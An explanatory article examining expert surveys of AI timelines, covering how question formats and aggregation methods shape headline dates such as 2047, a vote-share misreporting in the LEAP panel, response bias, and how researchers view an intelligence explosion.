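One likely reason is that respondents take the options as hints. A list that runs to 40 or 50 years may suggest that such a wait is reasonable, while asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% implies that it will get that high. Neither format is a better guide to what researchers really think, and many of them probably had no settled view before someone asked.

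Surveys can therefore be compared safely only when their question formats match. Müller and Bostrom used fixed probabilities in 2012 and 2013, and their respondents' median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040. The 2023 respondents who answered in that format also gave 2040, but for a more demanding definition. The format accounts for part of the gap between the older survey's 2040 and the 2023 survey's combined figure of 2047, a gap that makes the earlier respondents seem more optimistic.

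Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, whichever 2023 group is used for the comparison. The combined forecast in 2022 put HLMI 37 years away. A year later, even the fixed-years group, which gave later dates than the fixed-probabilities group, put it 34 years away. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the fixed-probabilities answers go back to 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, gives medians of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. By 2023 these had fallen to 40, 70 and 100 years.

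In all three surveys, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

### From individual answers to one curve

Whichever format they saw, all respondents ended up supplying three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues turned each person's three pairs into a smooth curve that gives the chance of HLMI within *t* years of the survey. They took the curve from the gamma family, which has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale θ:

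F(*t*) = (1 / Γ(*k*)) ∫ *x*^(*k*−1) e^(−*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from 0 to *t*/θ

Here Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. For each person, the team's software chose the *k* and θ that minimized the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. The team then averaged everyone's curves at each year. That average reaches 50% in 2047.

An invented example with three respondents shows what this does:

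| Chance of HLMI within | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 40% | 75% | 98% |
| Moderate | 15% | 40% | 80% |
| Doubter | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Average | 18.7% | 39% | 61% |

Joining the points with straight lines keeps the arithmetic simple. The average is 39% at 20 years and 61% at 50 years, so it reaches 50% halfway between them, at 35 years. The moderate rises from 40% to 80% over the same period and reaches 50% a quarter of the way along, at about 27 years. Fitted gamma curves give roughly 30 years for the average and 26 for the moderate, a smaller gap in the same direction.

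The average is later because of the doubter. The other two alone average 27.5% at 10 years and 57.5% at 20 years, and cross 50% at 17.5 years, so including the doubter doubles the wait. The effect is larger at higher probabilities. The moderate reaches 80% in 50 years, but the average takes 400 years if the doubter's estimate keeps rising by one percentage point a decade. Even when the other two are certain, the average can't reach 80% until the doubter reaches 40%.

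Someone might average the dates instead of the probabilities. On the same assumption, the doubter reaches 50% after 500 years, the optimist after 13 and the moderate after about 27, which gives an average of 180 years. The published method averages probabilities, which was necessary because some people answered "never". In 2023 the team recorded "never" as 100 million years. On a probability curve, that means a chance of about zero in any year that matters, but a handful of such answers would dominate an average of dates. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, which three "never" answers among the roughly 390 people asked in that format would be enough to produce.

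These useless averages do show how few respondents answered "never". The mean for a 50% chance of HLMI was only 1,310 years. A single "never" among some 860 respondents would have pushed it past 100,000 years, so apparently nobody gave that answer. In Müller and Bostrom's survey a decade earlier, 4.1% of respondents answered "never".

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts, questioning each step between the raw responses and the headline forecast. The survey had fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers, but a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three. The fit was extremely poor for more than 15% of responses. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every answer exactly,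 and the combined forecast hardly changed, so objections to the survey's choice of curve have little bearing on its result.

Other choices make a large difference. Adamczewski treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question, gave them equal weight, and took the median of the curves at each year instead of their average.

| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
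| HLMI, average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The recalculated FAOL date of 2110 differs slightly from the published 2116.)

A writer can therefore use the same answers to report either a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047 or a 20% chance by 2048. The average for FAOL stays below 80% until 2843 because, as in the example of the three respondents, a minority gave it almost no chance. Using the median removes their influence.

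The pooled forecast also has weaknesses. When asked about FAOL in 2080 or 2100, one large group gives a probability close to 0% and another close to 100%, so a median that falls between them describes a view that few people hold. Pooling the two questions adds another compromise, between answers that are decades apart. Adamczewski expresses only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and very low confidence that the median is.

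Adamczewski's firmest recommendation is to show how much researchers disagree. A quarter of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Earlier charts drew a narrow 95% band around the average, which is easy to misread. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, and it is narrow because there were thousands of respondents. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart.

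The forecasts behind LEAP's medians are similarly spread out. The median expert gave 60% for a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but according to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less.

Articles that cite the 2023 survey seldom seem to report the later date, for FAOL. Adamczewski looked at 20 of them and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is small, but it fits with 2047 having become the standard figure. Adamczewski suggests summarizing the results by saying that surveyed experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. Grace, who has led all four surveys, also warns against relying on exact numbers, and describes the forecasts as "rough estimates" in a methodological *FAQ* (Grace, 2025).

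### The "23% chance" that was a share of votes

Survey organizers can also describe a result wrongly. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, announced the panel's first results. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer.

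No panelist had given either probability. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The 23% was the average forecast of a share of votes. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), by Yarrow Bouchard, explains the difference using the example of an election. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote might have a 70% or 90% chance of victory, rather than a 55% chance.

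The pseudonymous blogger titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025). A version of that example goes as follows. An expert thinks rapid progress has probability *p*. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to recognize it, and if it doesn't, 20% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is

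0.9 × *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*)

An expert who believes that *p* is 23% should therefore forecast a share of 36%. By the same formula, an expert who forecasts a share of 23% believes that *p* is only about 4%. The share equals the probability only in special cases, such as when the expert is sure that the panel will be unanimous and right.

The expert's best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores these forecasts by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share, 36% in this example. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely outcome.

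Few panelists are likely to have done this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what panelists were meant to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted to misreading it. If most panelists made the same mistake and gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original headline was roughly right by accident, but nobody can now tell how many did.

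The institute asked about votes because experts may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the votes and score the forecasts against them. Ezra Karger of the institute added that a panelist with stubborn personal views can still give useful information about what the group will conclude. titotal agreed that some questions should be scoreable but wanted the institute to also ask for the probability directly.

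By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected the report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Articles written before the correction may still report a "23% chance". LEAP's later AGI forecast also relies on a vote, but in that one the panelists at least gave a probability.

Bouchard originally objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slowest, AI handled about half of all freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours, and robots loaded dishwashers in some homes. Respondents who expected much less progress had no scenario that matched their view, and the label "slow" may have led others to treat that much progress as the minimum. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that "best matching" covers outcomes below the slow scenario and that some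 people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

A year later, the slow scenario seems too cautious in at least one respect. In that scenario, human-run laboratories would still make almost all genuine scientific breakthroughs in 2030, but AI had already gone beyond that in mathematics by September 2026. Even so, Bouchard was right that a question whose lowest answer is already high can't show how many experts expected less progress.

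## Judge how far those forecasts can be trusted

Even a well-worded survey question can produce a misleading date if the respondents are unrepresentative or if nobody is good at forecasting AI progress. Readers need to know who answered and who didn't to judge the sample, and they can judge the forecasters by comparing earlier predictions with what has happened since.

### The 15% who answered

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. If the other 85% would have answered differently, the results suffer from non-response bias, which in the worst case could overturn any finding. For example, if half of the respondents expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by a certain year, the share among everyone contacted could be as low as 7.5%, if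 no non-respondent agrees, or as high as 92.5%, if they all do.

In a comment on Grace's forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a user called lilly argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey, that people who knew AI Impacts' earlier work were more likely to take part, and that respondents probably earned less than non-respondents and worked more often in universities. The user also pointed out that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%.

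Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied by asking how large the bias could be. If a share *q* of respondents hold some view, and people who hold it are *r* times as likely to respond as people who don't, the true share is

*q* / (*q* + *r*(1 − *q*))

About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the true share would be about 18%. Christiano thought even a twofold effect would be surprising, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. The largest differences AI Impacts measured between groups, such as academia and industry, were around 1.5-fold. An effect of that size would put the true share between 31% and 50%. With the same effect, if half of the respondents expect HLMI by some year, between 40% and 60% of all the researchers would.

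AI Impacts tried to limit the bias and measure what remained. It paid respondents $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after a trial in which paid invitations clearly drew more responses than unpaid ones. Grace and colleagues report that 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 left without answering anything. Of the rest, 95% finished, which means few of them can have quit because they objected to the questions. Only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, so the sample can't have been mostly enthusiasts.

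The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, and people from Asia at 84%. Most of these traits had no significant connection with the dates people gave, except that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia dated HLMI 11 years earlier. They made up 39% of those who dated HLMI. If they responded at 84% of the average rate, they would be about 46% of everyone contacted, and correcting for their underrepresentation would bring the forecast forward by less than a year. By comparison, the choice between two question formats moved the same forecast by 17 years.

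These checks only cover traits that a stranger can look up, so nobody knows what the non-respondents believe. Grace lists this among the survey's remaining weaknesses and suggests that a future survey could pay some people far more than $50 to see whether their answers differ. An earlier offer of $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate, which lilly found hard to believe. The 15% response rate is a good reason to ignore small differences in the results but not to discard the results altogether, because a bias large enough to move the date by decades would have to be much stronger than any AI Impacts found.

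Even if everyone surveyed responded, one bias would remain. Another commenter, Joshua Blake, pointed out that people who become AI researchers tend to be those who find AI promising.

### How dates differ between groups

Selection by career is much stronger among people who work on the dangers of AI. In February 2026, before a private summit, 59 leaders in existential-risk and AI safety work gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, defined as machines being able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033, and 73% named 2035 or earlier.

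Forecasters who sign up for AI prediction contests also give early dates. Epoch AI, a research group, reports on a public forecasting survey that 421 people took around the start of 2025. Most were recruited through social media and a newsletter, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Group | Asked in | Event | Median or combined date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conference authors | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
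| Public forecasting survey | About January 2025 | HLMI | 2030 |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | Automation of over 90% of jobs | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Selection does not explain all of the 14-year gap between the safety leaders' and the conference authors' forecasts. The safety leaders answered more than two years later, had a lower bar, and named a year for a fixed probability. When asked in that format, the conference authors gave 2040. The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) are a better comparison because they answered only two months after the safety leaders. Their definition of AGI left out physical work, which several safety leaders said had made their own dates later. Yet the LEAP experts' median was 17 years later than the safety leaders'. Part of that gap may arise because LEAP's definition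 required AI to outperform a top professional in every desk job, but selection probably explains much of it.

Someone who expects AGI in 2100 has little reason to spend a career guarding against it now. The summit's organizers also chose whom to invite, and critics within the field complained that they favored one school of thought. Opinions differ even more about risk. The median safety leader gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, while the median conference author gave 5% when asked about AI causing such an outcome within a century.

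The safety leaders are an unusual group, but they could still be right, since they may know more about the question. Among the conference authors, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues can't tell whether thinking about the issue caused the worry or resulted from it. Early dates also come from outside the safety field. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that most of its respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years, though these people use AI forecasts more than they make them.

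### Incentives

Money and reputation could also affect what people believe. Many employees of frontier labs own shares in them, and investors will pay more for a company that seems close to AGI. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching those of Nobel laureates in most disciplines. But lab employees see models that nobody outside the lab has used, so their early forecasts may reflect better information as well as self-interest.

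Academics may lean the other way. Few universities can afford to train the largest models, so a professor's research looks more valuable if scaling is not enough and the field needs new ideas. A distant date is also a safe forecast. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes "Platt's law", a joke that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away, which is soon enough to interest the audience but late enough that the forecaster will probably have retired.

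Safety researchers rely on donors who give because they think the danger is near, which may encourage early forecasts. But a researcher who names an early year loses credibility if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

Nobody has measured how much these possible biases shift anyone's predicted dates. AI Impacts keeps its responses anonymous, so respondents gain little by saying what an employer or donor would like to hear, though they may still be tempted to believe it. The surveyors could also have a reason to please their funders, since Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support AI safety work, paid for the 2023 survey. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please anyone, and that much of it went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

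### Forecasts for particular tasks

AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in 2016 and 2022. In 2023 Alexander compared both sets of answers with what AI had done by then. A selection appears below, with the Putnam result added.

| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting routine | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
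| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a person | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

The 2016 respondents were not consistently too early or too late, but their forecasts scored only a little better than answering 50% every time. By Alexander's count, they were too early on six tasks and too late on six. Levermore (2023) also scored their forecasts and judged that ten milestones had happened by March 2023, when the respondents had expected nine. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), was 0.21. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

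The 2022 respondents made poor forecasts. AI achieved nine of the tasks earlier than they predicted and none later, and for eight of those nine they had given less than a 10% chance of success so soon. AI had already achieved some of these tasks, such as poker, when the survey went out, so respondents might have assumed the questions were about something harder. But ChatGPT achieved five others about three months after the survey closed, and the median forecasts for those ranged from four to ten years.

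Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a delay that sounded reasonable rather than predicting a date. If someone says "about six years" in both 2016 and 2022 for a moderately hard task that AI first manages in 2023, the first forecast is off by about one year and the second by about five. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had a particular year in mind, and it would have moved six years if they always gave the same delay. Forecasts for HLMI did not follow this pattern, since the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

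These forecasts are easier to show to be too late than too early, because AI Impacts counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. The Angry Birds forecast may therefore have been right if no such lab tried the task.

### The Putnam and the Millennium Prize

The survey asked when AI would "perform as well as the best human entrants" in the Putnam, an annual mathematics contest for undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90. The 2016 forecast was therefore off by 26 years, and the 2022 forecast by two.

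The 2023 survey added a harder task, in which an AI is given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and must solve one "without more input from humans". Grace and colleagues give the combined forecast in their preprint as 27 years, or 2050. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, less than three years after the survey.

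Whether that result meets the exact wording depends on how much human input it had. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. But the survey task did not require solving that problem. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Even if Buckmaster is right, the forecast was more than two decades too late.

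Other forecasts about the same prize have different conditions. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035, but AI had to find the solution independently and a peer-reviewed journal had to publish it, so an announcement alone would not settle the question. The event was less surprising given forecasts made closer to it. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, last updated on June 26, 2026, listed a 23% chance that Anthropic in particular would solve a Millennium problem by December.

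The 2023 respondents also expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals by 2045. The task's full wording requires AI to do this "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself. Solving a famous problem doesn't count, because people had already stated it.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In LEAP's fourth survey wave, in November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

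A reader of that article added that the section held only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the best earlier models had solved one each, three in total. With so few problems, two or three lucky solutions can shift a score by years of expected progress. Still, the error fits a pattern, as the institute had found in September 2025 that both subject experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on the older benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts).

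The 421 people in the public forecasting survey did better. Epoch AI compared their median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
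| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey participants' forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Timing helped the participants, because about two thirds of them answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

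The survey's participants did worse at predicting AI's effects outside the tests. Although they were AI enthusiasts, they underestimated its commercial effects, and they overestimated how much attention it would get. The survey gave an out-of-date figure for starting revenue, which was really about $6.4 billion. Even if participants had known this and assumed that revenue would triple, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion. They also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. They expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did.

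### From benchmarks to AGI

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that these forecasters had a median HLMI date of 2030 and were about right on benchmarks, which "would naively indicate" that HLMI is on track for 2030. But participants who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, so the scores give no reason to prefer the early date.

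Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AGI soon, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades and puts less weight on benchmarks. An AI can beat the human baseline on RE-Bench, for instance, and still be unable to run a research project, because the benchmark's tasks are clearly defined and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code.

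The forecasts also cover different time spans. A one-year benchmark forecast mostly extends a visible trend, and the forecaster soon learns the result. Forecasts of AGI take decades to check. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, which proved far too early. The median dates in the surveys have not arrived, so nobody can score them yet. The closest substitute is a long-range forecast of a single hard task, and the forecasts for the Putnam and the Millennium Prize were wrong by more than 20 years.

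Both of those mathematical forecasts were too late, but subtracting 20 years from every date in the surveys would be a mistake for definitions that include physical work. The 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to wire a new house by 2040, ten years before it solved a famous mathematical problem. AI solved the mathematical problem first, and people still do the wiring. The dates for HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) depend on the slowest task, however early AI can do the others. The record in mathematics and programming is a better reason to expect AI to match people early at desk work, the kind of AGI that LEAP asks about, though that date also depends on the slowest job.

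## Find out whether researchers expect an intelligence explosion to follow

A researcher who expects AGI by 2047 may have no view on what would come after it. AI Impacts asked about that separately, so its surveys directly measure whether researchers expect a singularity soon after AGI. Newer evidence comes from interviews, a small forecasting study and two public statements, all from small or self-selected groups.

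### The argument and the two forecasts

In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked participants how likely an argument about AI progress was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Participants answered on a five-step scale from "quite unlikely" to "quite likely". Grace and colleagues report that the median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was "about even chance" (41–60%).

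In two other questions, respondents gave probabilities assuming that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had arrived. The median answer to each was again the same in 2022 and 2023.

| Event | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

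The 2016 medians were the same, except that the 60% figure was 50%. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but considered one a substantial possibility.

They show the full spread of ratings only as a bar chart, without percentages. The chart's scale stops at 30%, so no single answer can have been much more common than that. Because the median fell in the middle option, no more than half of the participants can have rated the argument likely or quite likely, and no more than half can have rated it unlikely or quite unlikely. If about 30% at most chose the middle, each side had at least 20%. (The chart's labels give the percentage ranges in reverse, with 0–20% beside "quite likely", so it is safer to go by the words.)

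Most participants rated the argument for an intelligence explosion at "about even chance" or higher, but most also rated it at "about even chance" or lower, so journalists can draw opposite headlines from the same answers.

### Why an even chance is not an expectation

The median participant gave the argument an "even chance" of being correct, which falls short of expecting an intelligence explosion, because expecting something means thinking it more likely than not. The rating is also weaker evidence than it seems, since the argument claimed only that the feedback loop *could* produce a tenfold speed-up. Someone who gives that speed-up a 15% chance might still call the argument likely to be correct. Participants were also rating what would follow if AI did nearly all research, so a person who doubts that AI will ever do so could still agree with the argument.

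The two forecasts are better evidence because they concern what would happen. If the median chance of a dramatic speed-up rises evenly from 20% after two years to 80% after 30, it is about 26% after five years and reaches 50% after 16. By the same method, the chance that AI is vastly better than people at all professions reaches 50% about 24 years after HLMI. These figures are rough, and both dates would be earlier if the chances rose steeply at first. But the typical participant gave the second outcome a 10% chance within two years, which does not support predictions of superintelligence within months of AGI.

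"About even chance" was also the middle option of five, a natural choice for someone with no firm opinion. This may help explain why the ratings stayed the same from 2016 to 2023 while the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. Another explanation is that participants had learned a lot about how fast AI was improving but very little about what would happen once AI did the research itself.

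### Who would do the research

The argument begins with AI doing nearly all research, and the 2023 participants expected AI research to be one of the later jobs to be automated. The full automation of labor (FAOL) group gave dates for four occupations and put AI researcher last, after surgeon. Its date for AI researcher was also later than the other group's date for HLMI. When the FAOL group suggested jobs that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 suggestions, compared with 77 for the sciences and 56 for health care.

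People may overestimate how hard their own work is to automate, and these participants were already changing their minds. Among those who named a year for a fixed probability, the average estimated time until a 50% chance of automating AI researchers, excluding extreme answers, fell by about 22 years between 2022 and 2023. The estimate fell by about six years for surgeons and three and a half for retail salespeople.

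Another question bears on how much a large AI workforce would help. Participants estimated how much halving each of five inputs would have reduced AI progress over the previous decade. They thought a slower fall in the cost of computing would have reduced it most, and that halving researchers' effort, funding, work on training data or progress in algorithms would have mattered less. Automated researchers would multiply the effort but would not immediately make computing cheaper, so this is a reason to doubt a tenfold speed-up. The evidence is weak, though, because suspiciously many participants answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

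Long before AI could do the research itself, most participants thought that AI progress was accelerating. In 2023, 60% said their area had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said the first half. Someone who says AI progress is speeding up is therefore not necessarily describing an intelligence explosion.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Survey answers reveal little about people's reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven interviewees worked at frontier labs and four used to work at one. Nine were at universities, including five doctoral students, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

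Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. At least 11 people must therefore have both named the risk and expressed such doubts. Their concern doesn't show that they expect explosive growth, since a person can worry about a 10% chance of something terrible.

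Participants also named risks that could arise from a moderate speed-up, not only from an intelligence explosion. In 18 interviews, they said that automated AI research would make every other danger from AI worse, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

The interviewers asked participants whether they expected an intelligence explosion, which they defined as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process could continue without people. The paper gives no count of the answers, but it reports that all but two participants were comfortable discussing an explosion, or at least speculating about one, as a natural consequence of automating AI research. Participants differed greatly on when it would happen and how quickly. One lab researcher objected to the "all or nothing view" and expected gradual change.

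The most common technical doubt was computing power, which came up in 11 interviews, while a shortage of data came up in five. Fifteen participants, both optimists and skeptics, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical. Two others thought AI would produce ideas easily but struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

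Participants in 22 of the interviews discussed milestones or evidence that could change their minds. The same doctoral student would be impressed if AI proposed a new way to refine trained models and showed that it worked at large scale, or found a much more efficient way to do the initial training. The student expected AI to do something like this within one or two years. A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see AI get better at judging research ideas in fields it had not been trained on. Several people cited METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete. One lab researcher estimated that AI's time horizon was perhaps five doublings away from 40 hours.

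### Why labs and universities disagree

Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path from the coding tools of 2025 to automated AI research. Academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome, though one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.

Lab researchers said they had seen firsthand how fast AI improved. One former lab researcher recalled hearing arguments two and four years earlier that progress would not continue, and said these "just turned out to be false". All the participants at frontier labs regularly discussed self-improving AI at work and said these discussions were encouraged. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, writes that researchers at top AI companies worry most about automating their own jobs.

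The academics described a culture of skepticism. Field and colleagues trace it to decades of unfulfilled promises about AI and to a review system that rewards criticism. One doctoral student said that a researcher who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another doubted that most AI researchers even think about it. A lab researcher suspected that academics also feared losing funding.

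Most of these reasons explain why people hold a belief without showing whether it is true. Participants also said that believers tend to leave universities for the labs and that labs have investors to impress, but these explanations do not show whether the belief is true either. The lab researchers' experience is real evidence, because they use models before anyone else does. But in 2025 people still ran the teams whose fast progress they had seen, so their experience could not show how much faster AI would improve without people running the work.

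The two sides can also interpret the same facts differently. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes how some observers see researchers' use of AI as the start of a self-improvement loop, while others see it as more like the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

The gap may widen if labs stop releasing their best systems. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected labs to keep AI that could do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The usual reasons for keeping it internal were that a release would help competitors and that serving customers would use up computing power needed for research. If labs did this, academics would have less evidence to check what lab researchers told them.

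Opinion may differ between countries too. A professor from China said people there considered an intelligence explosion years away or impossible, and that Chinese companies were more interested in applications that make money. Some participants described similar skepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom, but these are impressions from a handful of people.

The result from 20 of the 25 participants can't be generalized to 80% of AI researchers. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, some of them made at a training program for AI alignment research. The team deliberately looked for people who disagreed, but most participants had already shown an interest in the subject.

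The order of the questions could also have influenced the answers. Before asking about an intelligence explosion, the interviewer brought up *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from roughly AGI to superintelligence within a year. Field alone sorted the answers into themes, and the AI model Claude classified people's positions for the charts. Nobody measured whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way.

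### A forecast of threefold acceleration

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study soon after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. In it, eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would at least triple in speed before 2029.

The study measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. Doubling the computing power and halving the amount that algorithms need to get the same result would quadruple effective compute. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by the same factor in a two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

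| Condition | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The second row directly tests whether the forecasters expected capable AI to speed up progress. Both groups thought threefold acceleration before 2029 was unlikely, even if AI could do a month-long research project better than people. That condition more than doubled the superforecasters' estimate but hardly changed the experts'.

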